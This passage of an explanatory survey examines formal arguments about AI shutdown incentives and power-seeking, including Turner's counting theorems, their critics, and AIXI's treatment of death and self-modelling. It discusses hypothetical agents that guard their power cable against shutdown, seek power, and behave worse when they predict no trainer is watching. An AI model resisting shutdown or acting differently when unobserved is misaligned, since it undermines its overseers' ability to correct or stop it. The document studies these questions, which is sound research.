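In all these sums, stopping did not undo what the program had already earned, but for some goals it would. For example, two programs might each have ten steps to run and a 0.9 chance of surviving each one. The first plants a tree at every step, and its goal is the number of trees standing at the end. The second resembles Barnett's program. It adds 1 to a variable x in its own memory at every step, and its goal is the value of x at the end. If it stops early, its memory is wiped and x is lost.

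The planter expects 6.51 trees, because every tree it plants before a failure still counts. The memory program ends with 10 if it reaches the tenth step, which has a probability of 0.9⁹ = 0.39, and with nothing otherwise, so it expects 3.87. Now offer both the usual one-step repair:

| | Without repair | With repair | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees standing | 6.51 | 6.66 | 0.14 |
| Value of x in memory | 3.87 | 5.37 | 1.50 |

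The two programs work at the same rate and hold the same beliefs about the hazard, but the repair is worth about ten times as much to the memory program. The memory program would make the repair even if it took two steps, while the planter would not. It also makes the repair when it has as few as six steps to run, while the planter needs at least ten.

The difference grows towards the end of the run. If stopped just before the last step, the planter leaves one tree unplanted, while the memory program loses everything it has stored. The planter has no reason to keep running once it finishes its work, but the memory program has to last until somebody reads x.

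A successor does not help the memory program either, because it can raise only the x in its own memory, whereas trees planted by another machine count as much as the planter's own. The memory program's q is therefore zero however capable the successor is, unless the program's goal also counts the successor's x.

A power cut defeats the memory program's goal only if it erases x. If a disk preserves x while the machine is off, the program is in roughly the same position as the planter, whose trees remain after it stops. An operator who wants the program to accept a shutdown could therefore start by making a backup. An agent with a goal in the outside world may also need to keep running to protect what it has achieved. If loggers would fell the trees as soon as the planter stopped, the planter would have as much to lose from a shutdown as the memory program does without a backup.

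### Counting the goals that favour survival

So far the goal has stayed fixed while the beliefs changed. Evaluating the claim about "most goals" requires varying the goal while holding the agent's knowledge of its world fixed, as *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does.

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. They add rewards separately, using a reward function that assigns a number to each state. The agent follows whichever policy is best for that reward function. They describe each possible future by how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. To calculate a policy's value, they multiply each state's discounted visit count by its reward and add up the results.

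Shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself, like the end of a run in Murphy's account. An agent that enters it has only one possible future, while an agent in another state usually has several to choose from. In this setting, though, the shutdown state can have a nonzero reward, even the highest of any state, so the theorem does not assume that an agent gets nothing once it is off.

Here is a small example. A robot can switch itself off, or it can enter a workshop and go on from there to a charging dock or a window, where it stays. It maximises its average reward over an endless run, so only the final state matters. Give the three final states the rewards 3, 2 and 1 in every possible order:

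| Off | Dock | Window | Best final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Dock |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Dock |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Window |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Window |

The robot stays on in four cases out of six. Any three different numbers would give the same result.

The proof swaps the rewards of Off and Dock in each row where Off is best. Each swap produces a row where Dock is best, and different starting rows produce different results, so staying on is best in at least as many rows as switching off. Staying on is also best in the rows where Window is best, which gives it a strict majority, whereas without Window the two counts would be equal.

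The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by shuffling its rewards among the states. Saying that "most reward functions" favour one option over another means that in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first option as favour the second. This count weights all members equally, so it doesn't show which reward functions a designer is likely to write or a training process is likely to produce.

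With a thousand final states and a thousand different rewards, Off would be best in only one shuffle out of a thousand. Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules of movement but allowing any rewards. A player caught by a ghost stays in a "game over" state forever, while one who survives can still reach thousands of other final states. For most reward functions, then, it is best not to die at once, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

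The tendency is weaker in impatient agents. A robot with a discount factor of 0 compares only Off with the workshop, so the count is even again. For discount factors below 1, the proof needs a closer match, in which the futures available after one action include a copy of all those available after the other.

The map includes the robot's beliefs about shutdown. If the robot believed that every route led to Off, all six rows would be ties.

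### From a count to a forecast

Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would generally prevent their own deactivation if they could. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that counting how many shuffled goals favor survival tells us little about any particular agent. A robot whose rewards are 3 for Off, 2 for Dock and 1 for Window will switch itself off, and the other five ways of assigning those rewards do not affect its choice.

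Shuffled versions of the robot's values would matter if it could easily have ended up with one of them instead. Thorstad doubts that this is generally true. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most shuffles of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. His upbringing did not pick his values at random, and training does not pick an AI system's values at random either. Turner and colleagues concede much of this, noting that some shuffles may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

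Later work tries to connect the count to trained agents. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider what a trained agent does in new situations. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) criticises Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have been optimal in training. Under this assumption, training would not affect what the agent does in states it has not visited. An agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would still be as likely as not to steal an albino snake. Current models generalise far better than that, though not perfectly, so even odds are a poor estimate for them.

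The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Suppose the designers replace Off with a hundred connected rooms, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. The robot can move between the rooms but never leave, and it only counts sheep there. If every final state has a different reward, the best one lies in Dreamland in 100 cases out of 102, so most reward functions now favour going in. Either designers can solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat the hundred rooms as one, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what agents do. The second answer seems right, because a count of states is informative only if the agent's goal distinguishes between them.

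### Keeping options open

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are a random draw. He first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would be useful to him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take. In the power cable example, the gain may likewise be positive but smaller than c.

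Gallow then randomly assigns a desirability to each possible course of events. The draws are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below it. In any one-off choice between two acts, an agent with these random desires is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is fatal. This matches the case of the robot that has no window.

Biases appear when an agent makes a series of choices. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent with random desires can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes, it waits unless today's is the one it wants most, so it waits with a probability of four in five. Gallow finds biases towards acts that allow more choices later, towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's desires, but no general bias towards survival. He illustrates this with an agent that can take a safe option,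 which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it is still alive. An agent with random desires will probably pull the trigger, because more of its possible plans begin that way.

The roulette example is contrived, because the safe option leaves the agent alive with nothing further to decide. Usually, an agent keeps some choices by staying on and loses them all if it is shut down. When this is so, Gallow's bias towards choices and the theorem about shutdown both favour staying on, but neither result guarantees that it will be so in a particular case.

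In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) replies to Gallow that the direction of the incentive does not depend on any random draw. If a goal requires the agent to run for a certain time, stopping sooner means less of the goal gets done. This is correct, but only for goals that need this agent's continued work, so the argument assumes the second and third beliefs. Clark also accepts that an incentive of unknown size is not yet a prediction.

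In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original thesis. He points out that Gallow and Thorstad mostly find gaps in the existing arguments and do not claim to have disproved the thesis. His model replaces streams of rewards with finite decision trees, in which the agent may rank the final outcomes in any way. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that an observer has no reason to expect one outcome to rank above another. On several definitions of power, he finds that power is useful for most such rankings, and he counts survival as a form of power because a dead agent has none. However, many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goal, and the result gives no prediction for those pairs.

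Tarsney expects better predictions for agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. To see why, suppose the robot could enter a control room from which it could reach Off, Dock or Window at any time. Entering would be at least as good as any alternative in all six rows. This includes the two in which the robot wants to be off, because it could still switch itself off later. Few agents can count on having that much control, or on losing nothing by waiting.

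### Agents with several goals

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* contains a further objection that does not depend on how we count goals. Survival may be useful for one of an agent's goals without being useful for all of them taken together. Thorstad argues that even if we know survival is useful for one goal, we cannot infer what the agent will do without knowing its other goals and how much weight each goal has.

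Suppose the chess program also gives some weight to its operator's wishes, and the operator has asked it to leave the power cable alone. Guarding the cable still gains 4 expected wins and loses 2, for a net gain of 2. If the program counts ignoring the request as equivalent to losing 1 game, it guards the cable. If it counts ignoring the request as equivalent to losing 3 games, it leaves the cable alone, even though survival is as useful for chess as before.

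Extra goals can also strengthen the case for survival. A program that will play chess, balance a club's accounts and answer its letters tomorrow has three reasons to stay running. A goal holds an agent back only if it counts against the means of surviving, as respect for the people who want to switch it off would, and has enough weight. Bostrom infers that agents will pursue survival from the fact that it is useful to them. Thorstad is right that this does not follow deductively, but it could still be a good forecast for agents whose other goals are weak.

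A request to shut down can also change an agent's beliefs. A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows that, under six conditions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and try to cause shutdown if it prefers what it expects from being off. Thorstad replies that people seldom ask for an urgent shutdown without a reason, so the request is evidence that staying on may end badly.

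For example, the chess program might respond to an urgent request by assigning a probability of 0.1 to a hidden fault that would ruin the club and prevent 200 future wins. Running tomorrow would then be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 wins, so the program would choose to be off, even if its only goal were to win at chess. But if the fault would injure bystanders and not affect the chess, a program that counts only wins would guard its cable as before.

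## How a learning agent estimates its own chance of death

So far, a designer has supplied each program's belief about its hazard, as either a single number or a range. A more general learning agent has to discover from experience how its world works, including how likely the world is to destroy it. The standard formal model of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI's definition does not mention death, but its predictions contain a quantity that looks much like an estimated chance of dying. Researchers disagree about whether to interpret it that way, and their choice changes what the agent does.

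### A mixture of all computable models

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It does not know what rules produce the percepts, so it considers every computable model of its environment. Each model starts with a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that model. Simple environments are therefore exponentially more likely at the outset, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains. After each percept, AIXI multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that percept, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It uses the weighted average of the models' predictions to choose the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

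Each model is a program that reads random bits and prints percepts. Some print a few percepts and then halt, or enter a loop and never print again. A designer cannot reliably discard these programs, because no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will go on printing.

In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) shows why a universal predictor cannot avoid this kind of difficulty. Suppose a computable predictor could learn every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. Someone could write a program that runs the predictor at each step and prints a bit the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The program's output would be a computable sequence that the predictor never learns, so no such predictor can exist. Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin, whose theory of prediction AIXI extends, partly solved the problem by including programs that may stop. An algorithm can list all the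 programs in this larger set and approximate their weighted average from below, which it could not do for only the programs that never stop.

A model that may stop printing is a semimeasure, meaning its probabilities for the next percept add up to 1 or less. Campbell's *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability* gives an example in which a model assigns probability 0.6 to the output starting with 010, 0.3 to its starting with 0100 and 0.1 to its starting with 0101. The last two add up to 0.4, which is 0.2 less than the first. Once 010 has appeared, the model therefore gives probability 0.5 to the next bit being 0 and about 0.17 to its being 1, leaving about 0.33 for there being no next bit.

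This shortfall is the semimeasure loss. For a model ν, a history h and an action a that the agent has just taken,

L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over every percept e that could come next. AIXI's own loss is the average of its models' losses, weighted by its current confidence in each model.

### Missing probability as a chance of death

Solomonoff regarded the loss as a defect and rescaled the probabilities to remove it. Campbell argues for keeping it as a prediction that the output will end. He points out that every real source of data eventually stops, so a good predictor should be able to predict the end. He borrows the example of a process that lists the elements' stable isotopes in order of atomic weight. The process will stop after lead-208, the last stable isotope, and a predictor that always expects another symbol cannot predict this.

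In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define death for the agent AIXI as receiving no further percepts. AIXI's policy gives an action only for histories that end in a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent cannot act again. AIXI predicts percepts with a semimeasure, whose probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than one. The shortfall, called the semimeasure loss, is the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. Semimeasures can represent any sequence of death probabilities.

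A more familiar way to represent death is a death state, which the agent cannot leave, like the end of a run in Murphy's account. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent makes the same plans under both representations, provided the death state has a reward of 0. For any environment with missing probability, they build a companion environment with one new percept meaning "dead". The new percept receives all the missing probability, carries a reward of 0 and repeats for ever once it appears. Every other percept keeps its old probability, so the probabilities now add up to 1.

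A policy's value in either environment is a sum over possible histories, in which each term is a probability times a discounted reward. Histories without the "dead" percept have the same probabilities and rewards in both environments. The companion environment also contains histories in which the agent has died, but the reward after death is always 0, so these terms add nothing to the sum. Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments.

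When the probabilities that an agent's model assigns to its possible next percepts add up to less than 1, the agent plans as if the missing probability were its chance of dying and death gave a reward of 0 at every step. Its memory contains neither that 0 nor a symbol for death, only the percepts and their probabilities.

The proof depends on counting the rewards that the agent collects before it dies, which the original definition of AIXI with an endless horizon did not do. Leike and Hutter (2015) give an example in *On the Computability of AIXI*. An agent can take a reward of 1, after which the world ends, or a tiny reward, after which the world continues forever but gives no further reward. The original value function includes only histories that never end, so it scores the first option at 0 and the agent takes the tiny reward. Like the program in the last section whose variable x was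 wiped at shutdown, this agent loses credit for everything it has collected if it ends early. Martin and colleagues use a later definition, which counts each reward as it arrives, as the tree-planting program did.

### Why the zero point of the reward matters

If death is worth 0, the agent's attitude to it depends on whether living is worth more or less than 0. Martin and colleagues prove this first for an agent that already knows its environment, assuming that at least one available action has a nonzero value. If no reward is ever negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

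Designers usually treat the zero point of a reward scale as arbitrary. This works in ordinary models because the agent collects a reward at every step whatever it does. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so adding c to every reward adds 10c to the value of every policy and leaves their order unchanged. When some probability is missing and counts as a chance of death, the added amount is c times the discounted number of steps the agent expects to survive. That number differs between policies, so adding c can change their order.

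Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has three options. A safe job pays 0.5 at every step forever. A dangerous job pays 0.8 per step, but at each step the agent has a 0.1 chance of dying before the payment arrives. A switch ends the run immediately. The expected discounted number of payments is 10 for the safe job, 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.74 for the dangerous job and 0 for the switch. The table shows the value of each option after the designer adds the same number to both payments.

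| Added to each payment | Safe job | Dangerous job | Switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.79 | 0 | safe job |
| −0.6 | −1.00 | 0.95 | 0 | dangerous job |
| −1 | −5.00 | −0.95 | 0 | switch |

The agent's beliefs and the difference between the two payments are the same in every row. Only the zero point of the rewards changes, and this shifts the agent from caution to recklessness and then to ending its own run. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's choice, because it multiplies every value in a row by that number.

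An explicit death reward removes the dependence if it changes by the same amount as the other rewards. Suppose the designer replaces the missing probability with a death state that pays 0, then subtracts 1 from every reward, including the death reward. The safe job is now worth −5, the dangerous job −6.21 and the switch −10. Each value is 10 lower than in the first row, so the agent takes the safe job again. If the designer leaves the death reward at 0, the dependence returns. An ordinary learning program has the same weakness if its run ends in a state whose reward is fixed at zero.

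Death is the worst outcome for the agent if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the usual choice, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent capable enough to find a way to destroy itself would do so instead of improving itself further. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. Judging by the middle row of the table, the agent may also take risks instead of stopping if some rewards turn out to be slightly positive.

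### What survival teaches the agent

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate its chance of death from its history. Martin and colleagues prove that this estimate tends to 0 in a safe environment, where the true chance is always 0. The estimate also tends to 0 in a dangerous environment, even though the agent can die there.

The reason is that every dangerous model has a safe twin, which keeps the relative probabilities of the percepts but rescales them to add up to 1. This is Solomonoff's repair applied to a single model. If the dangerous model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 to two percepts and leaves 0.1 missing, the twin gives them 0.67 and 0.33. The twin gives a higher probability to whichever percept arrives, so AIXI's confidence in it rises relative to the dangerous model. Only the agent's death would favour the dangerous model, but the agent can't update its beliefs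 after it dies.

To put numbers on this, suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses. Either its hazard is 0.1 at every step, or it is in the safe twin of that world. It starts out 90 per cent confident in the danger, which is odds of 9 to 1. Each survived step has probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so after n steps the odds are

9 × 0.9ⁿ to 1.

| Steps survived | Confidence in the danger | Estimated hazard | Chance of lasting this long if the danger is real |
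|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.09 | 100% |
| 10 | 76% | 0.076 | 35% |
| 20 | 52% | 0.052 | 12% |
| 50 | 4.4% | 0.0044 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 0.00002 | 0.003% |

An agent in the dangerous world that reaches step 50 by luck is almost sure that it is safe, even though it still faces the same hazard of 0.1 as at the start. The program on the unfamiliar machine in the earlier example also grew more confident as it survived, but the lowest hazard among its hypotheses was 0.1, so its estimate could never fall below that. AIXI's estimate has no such lower limit, because AIXI always has a hypothesis with no hazard.

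This change in belief changes the agent's plan. With a discount factor of 0.9, the usual one-step repair gains about 0.32 in the dangerous world, as before, but wastes a step's earnings of 1 in the safe world. Repairing is therefore worthwhile only while the odds of danger are above about 3.1 to 1. At the start the odds are 9 to 1, so the agent repairs. If the offer of repair first comes after 11 survived steps, the odds have dropped to 2.8 to 1 and the agent declines, although the power supply is as unreliable as before.

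The agent's reasoning is sound. If there are 1,000 such agents, its starting beliefs imply that 900 are in dangerous worlds and 100 in safe ones. After 50 steps, about 5 of the 900 are still running, as are all 100 in safe worlds, so a survivor is right to be 96 per cent sure that it is safe. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, because the agent only ever sees histories in which it survived. The survivors in dangerous worlds are wrong about their own safety, but they had no evidence that could have shown them this.

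Warning signs have a limited effect on the agent's estimate of its chance of death. If the agent sees smoke, or watches ten similar machines in the same room burn out, it may well become more confident in dangerous models relative to simpler safe ones, and its estimated hazard may rise for a while. But a dangerous model that predicts the burnt-out neighbours has a safe twin that predicts them too, and differs only in predicting that this agent's percepts will continue. Each further step the agent survives strengthens the safe twin again.

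Martin and colleagues' strongest result is that AIXI's estimated chance of death tends to 0 along the path it follows, whatever the true risk. They prove that the total squared difference between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe twin is finite, so the difference must tend to 0. They compute this total over histories that the twin generates, in which the agent never dies. The result therefore describes what an agent would believe if it kept surviving. In a world with a constant 0.1 chance of death at each step, almost no agent survives long enough for the limit to matter.

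The result also covers only the actions that the agent takes. In another of Martin and colleagues' examples, an agent stands at the top of a cliff, where it is safe unless it jumps, which would certainly kill it. An agent with positive rewards never jumps, so its history is equally consistent with a deadly cliff and a harmless one. It becomes sure that it will live forever if it stays put, but not that it would survive the fall. If it begins with odds of 9 to 1 that the fall would kill it, the odds are still 9 to 1 after a million steps.

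This caution is useful near a real cliff, but the same mechanism can preserve a false belief. Suppose one button gives a reward of 0.1 per press. A second button gives a reward of 1 per press and is harmless, but the agent is 95 per cent sure that pressing it would be fatal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent values the first button at 1 and the second at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it keeps pressing the first and never learns that the second is harmless. More generally, researchers have found that AIXI may never come to act optimally if its starting weights are badly chosen. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration can alleviate this, for example by having the agent sometimes act on a randomly drawn hypothesis. Exploration would correct the belief about the button, but it would also eventually lead an agent that was unsure about the cliff to go over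 the edge.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest a different interpretation of the missing probability. When a program stops printing, the agent may infer only that the model makes no further predictions, not that the world has ended. The missing probability then measures how much the model leaves undetermined.

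In Campbell's example, a third of the probability was missing after 010. Under the death reading, that third is the chance that nothing follows. Under the ignorance reading, another bit does follow, but the model does not specify which. The probability that this bit is 0 lies between 0.5 and 0.83, depending on how much of the missing third is assigned to 0. The model therefore represents a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and the agent needs a rule for planning with such a set.

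Wyeth and Hutter examine a rule called the Choquet integral, which for these models amounts to assuming the worst. A policy's value is the expected reward it would earn if an adversary could assign the missing probability to any continuation of the history from the point where it went missing, and chose the assignment that did the most harm. The agent picks the policy with the highest value.

If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 at every later step. The death state also gives a reward of 0 at every step, so the two readings give every policy the same value. They can give different values when the lowest possible reward is not 0.

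Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows the difference. The agent can take action 1, which pays 1 and is safe, or action 2, which pays 2 but has a one in two chance of ending the history before the payment arrives. Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

Under the death reading, an agent that always takes action 2 is still running at step t with probability 1/2ᵗ, and the reward at that step has weight 1/2ᵗ, so the product is 1/4ᵗ. The policy is worth

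2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

The agent prefers safety. Under the worst-case rule, however, the adversary must continue the history with rewards from this environment, the lowest of which is 1. The risky policy then earns at least 1 at every step, worth 1 in total, plus an extra 1 for as long as the model keeps predicting, worth 1/3. Its total value is 4/3, and the agent prefers it. Wyeth and Hutter remark only that its value is higher under this rule, but the difference is large enough to reverse the agent's choice.

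Solomonoff's rescaling gives a different answer. It redistributes the missing probability among the percepts that the model predicts, so action 2 yields a reward of 2 every time.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 2 | Always action 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with a reward of 0 | 2/3 | 1 | action 1 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 4/3 | 1 | action 2 |
| Rescaling | 2 | 1 | action 2 |

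The worst-case rule also stops the agent's preference from depending on where the reward scale places zero. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, action 1 gives 0 and action 2 gives 1. Under the death reading, the risky policy is now worth 1/3 and the safe one 0, so the agent switches to the risky policy. Under the worst-case rule, both values fall by 1, also to 1/3 and 0, and the agent's preference stays the same. An agent with only negative rewards also has no reason to seek its own death under this rule, because an action that leaves the model with no predictions counts as the lowest reward forever.

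The choice of reading matters even more for agents with goals other than reward, which are the main subject of Wyeth and Hutter's work. On the death reading, a designer has to assign a value to a history that breaks off. For the tree planter, that value would be the trees already standing, and for the program with x in its memory, it would be zero. On the ignorance reading, the designer has to rank only complete, endless histories, and the decision rule handles the gaps.

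### Doubts about both readings

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match an agent's actual chance of dying. Wyeth explains the mismatch in an informal essay, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*. Histories are most likely to break off at points that are easy to describe, because short programs can stop there. A run of exactly 1,000 identical percepts is easy to describe but not especially dangerous. AIXI could also predict the destruction of its computer and still expect percepts afterwards, such as an endless black image, because its models contain percepts but no body that has to produce them. Its plans would then depend on the reward it expected with the black image, and the loss would play no part.

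Sterkenburg has a related objection. The theory's claim to be universal depends on the idea that a sequence of symbols can encode anything an agent might need to predict. If so, it can also encode the end of the world, and missing probability isn't needed to represent it. He regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device that makes a universal mixture possible, and doubts that they need an interpretation. Campbell would reply that if programs are treated as hypotheses, a program that stops should be treated as the hypothesis that its source stops. That is a reasonable way to predict the output of a black box with a printer attached. But an agent's percepts can stop or continue for reasons unrelated to its survival, so inferring the agent's death from the end of the output needs a further argument, which nobody seems to have supplied.

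These objections cast doubt on using the missing probability to forecast the agent's death, but they don't refute Martin and colleagues' theorems. An agent that values the missing probability at 0 behaves as the theorems describe, whether or not that probability tracks any danger to its hardware.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge a weakness in the ignorance reading, which is that ignorance alone is no reason to assume the worst. They suggest looking for a well-justified form of rescaling instead. Wyeth is more committed to the view that the missing probability is unallocated than to pessimism about it, and cites a result supporting that view. When part of a sequence follows a pattern and the rest is adversarial, the rescaled mixture can learn to predict the patterned part, whereas the original mixture fails. A reader of the essay defended moderate pessimism by arguing that AIXI cannot steer what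 it cannot predict, so those parts of the future will usually turn out worse than the parts it controls. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note introducing the later version of the work, Wyeth repeats that nobody has sufficiently justified the death reading and describes the case for pessimism as one line of evidence that needs further study.

### Limits of an uncomputable agent

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute its choices. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. Then an environment program could run a copy of that policy and give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent did what the copy did. If the agent did anything else, the environment would give a reward of 1 at every step from then on. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its own policy. But this environment is one of AIXI's models,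 with some positive starting weight w, and its weight never falls below w because it predicts every percept correctly. Departing from the policy is therefore always worth at least w. Eventually that is more than AIXI expects from following the policy, so the policy cannot be the best one.

A slightly weaker agent, whose choices are always within a small margin of the best, is easier to approximate. Leike and Hutter show that a program can approximate its choices ever more closely if the agent counts the rewards it earns before a history ends, though nobody can tell at any given moment how close the approximation is. Under the older definition, which counts only endless histories, even this approximation can be impossible.

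The theorems about death therefore describe an ideal agent, and Martin and colleagues warn that real agents may behave differently. The arithmetic behind the theorems applies more widely, to any program that plans or learns in the way described, even one with only two models. Missing probability still acts like a death with value 0, and survival still favours the safer of two hypotheses.

In a practical system, the amount of missing probability depends on the designer. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) replaces the universal mixture with a smaller one that a computer can handle. If every model in such a mixture gives the next percept a total probability of 1, the missing probability is always 0 and the agent has no implicit belief in its own death. To make the agent plan around shutdown, the designer must then add a death state to the models.

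Cutting the calculation short can also create missing probability unrelated to danger. Wyeth points out that an approximation has to cut off slow programs at some point, including some that would have printed their next percept if given more time. An agent that treated all the missing probability as its chance of death would therefore estimate a higher chance when it ran on a slower computer.

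## What the agent takes itself to be: code, body or copies

AIXI can estimate the chance that its percepts will stop, but that estimate doesn't refer to the computer running it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing that happens in the game can change how the player chooses. A real program runs on a machine inside the world it acts on, where other things can damage, rewrite or copy it. Its plans depend on which parts of that world, if any, it treats as itself.

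### The anvil objection

*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue by Rob Bensinger that draws on arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes what can go wrong when a program plans as if it were outside its world. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so the objection concerns a computable approximation that controls a robot. Such a robot might drop an anvil on its own head because its model of the world doesn't include the hardware that does its planning.

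Suppose the robot earns 1 per step and has a discount factor of 0.9, so it values carrying on at 10. It has noticed that dust on its camera lens sometimes lowers its reward. It gives a probability of 0.2 that smashing the camera housing with the anvil would clear its view for good and double its reward, and 0.8 that nothing would change. It scores dropping the anvil at 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12, so it drops it. The anvil destroys the robot, which earns nothing more.

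The robot would still have dropped the anvil if it had slightly suspected danger. If it gives probability d to earning nothing after the impact, dropping the anvil scores 12(1 − d), which is more than 10 as long as d is below one sixth. AIXI does have models in which rewards or percepts stop when an anvil falls, so the dispute is about whether its experience would give those models enough weight. People who see others crushed conclude that an anvil would crush them too, because they think of themselves as the same kind of thing. AIXI cannot reason this way directly because, although it can model other machines in detail, its own full decision procedure is too complex to appear in any of its models.

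### Teaching an outsider to avoid damage

The dialogue's defender of AIXI proposes having a human watch the robot and lower its reward whenever it reaches for the anvil. Since AIXI generalises very well from examples, it should soon avoid other dangerous objects too. In the example above, an expected penalty of more than 2 is enough to deter the robot. But the robot learns to predict when the trainer will be absent. If the penalty is 4 and the robot thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that anyone is watching, the expected penalty is only 1.6, so it still drops the anvil. The robot will also ignore any hazard that it expects the trainer to overlook.

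A better reply is that AIXI can learn to protect much of its hardware without a concept of itself. One of its models might simulate the physics of the laboratory and predict the signals on two cables, one from the camera and one that carries the reward. If the anvil crushes both cables, the model predicts no signal afterward. If the robot counts a dead reward cable as a reward of 0, the drop has a value of 0 under this model. The model doesn't have to represent the cables as belonging to the agent.

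The processor is harder to protect. In all of AIXI's models, actions arrive from outside as inputs, so no model contains a processor that chooses them. A model can still describe a world that stops responding to its inputs, like a game whose controller has broken. The defender suggests teaching AIXI such models through small, safe experiments, like holding a magnet to a fuse and letting the robot see its arm slow down.

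This works if the tampering affects the arm. If it affects the choice, the robot's record contains a bad action, and AIXI treats every recorded action as one it chose. It learns that the action had bad results, but not that something interfered. A variant could avoid this problem by recomputing, from its past percepts, what it would have chosen at each step. It would then notice that its recorded actions differ from the recomputed ones whenever someone holds a magnet to the processor, and could infer that an anvil would make the difference permanent. It would still be modelling a faulty controller, but it would have a reason to keep the anvil away.

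So the objection shows only that AIXI's definition does not guarantee that it will protect itself. With careful training, AIXI might well not destroy itself.

The most direct way to put the agent inside its model is to have it predict its actions by the same rules as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that does this, which they call joint AIXI. They test it on a simple environment in which each percept copies the action just taken. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule. By the earlier result about partly adversarial sequences, joint AIXI can fail to learn it if an adversary picks the actions. With rescaled probabilities, it learns this and other deterministic environments even then. In practice the agent would pick its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would ever choose actions that mislead it.

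### Code that the world can rewrite

Ordinary AIXI also assumes that its decision rule will stay the same. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, drop this assumption and let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They compare four agents that learn and plan in the same way but have different utility functions:

- **Reward-seeking.** Its utility at each step is the reward it receives, a number between 0 and 1. It counts a fixed number of future steps equally.
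- **Goal-seeking.** Its utility is 1 at the step when its observations meet a set goal, which can happen only once, and 0 at all other steps. It prefers to reach the goal sooner.
- **Prediction-seeking.** Its utility is 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, and 0 otherwise.
- **Knowledge-seeking.** Its utility is higher the less probable its history was under its starting beliefs. In effect, it tries to rule out as many models of the world as it can by a set time in the future.

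Before making the agents mortal, Ring and Orseau give each one a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's sensors that runs any program the agent sends it. At first the box passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can tell it to replace them. The box represents any shortcut a capable agent might use to control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

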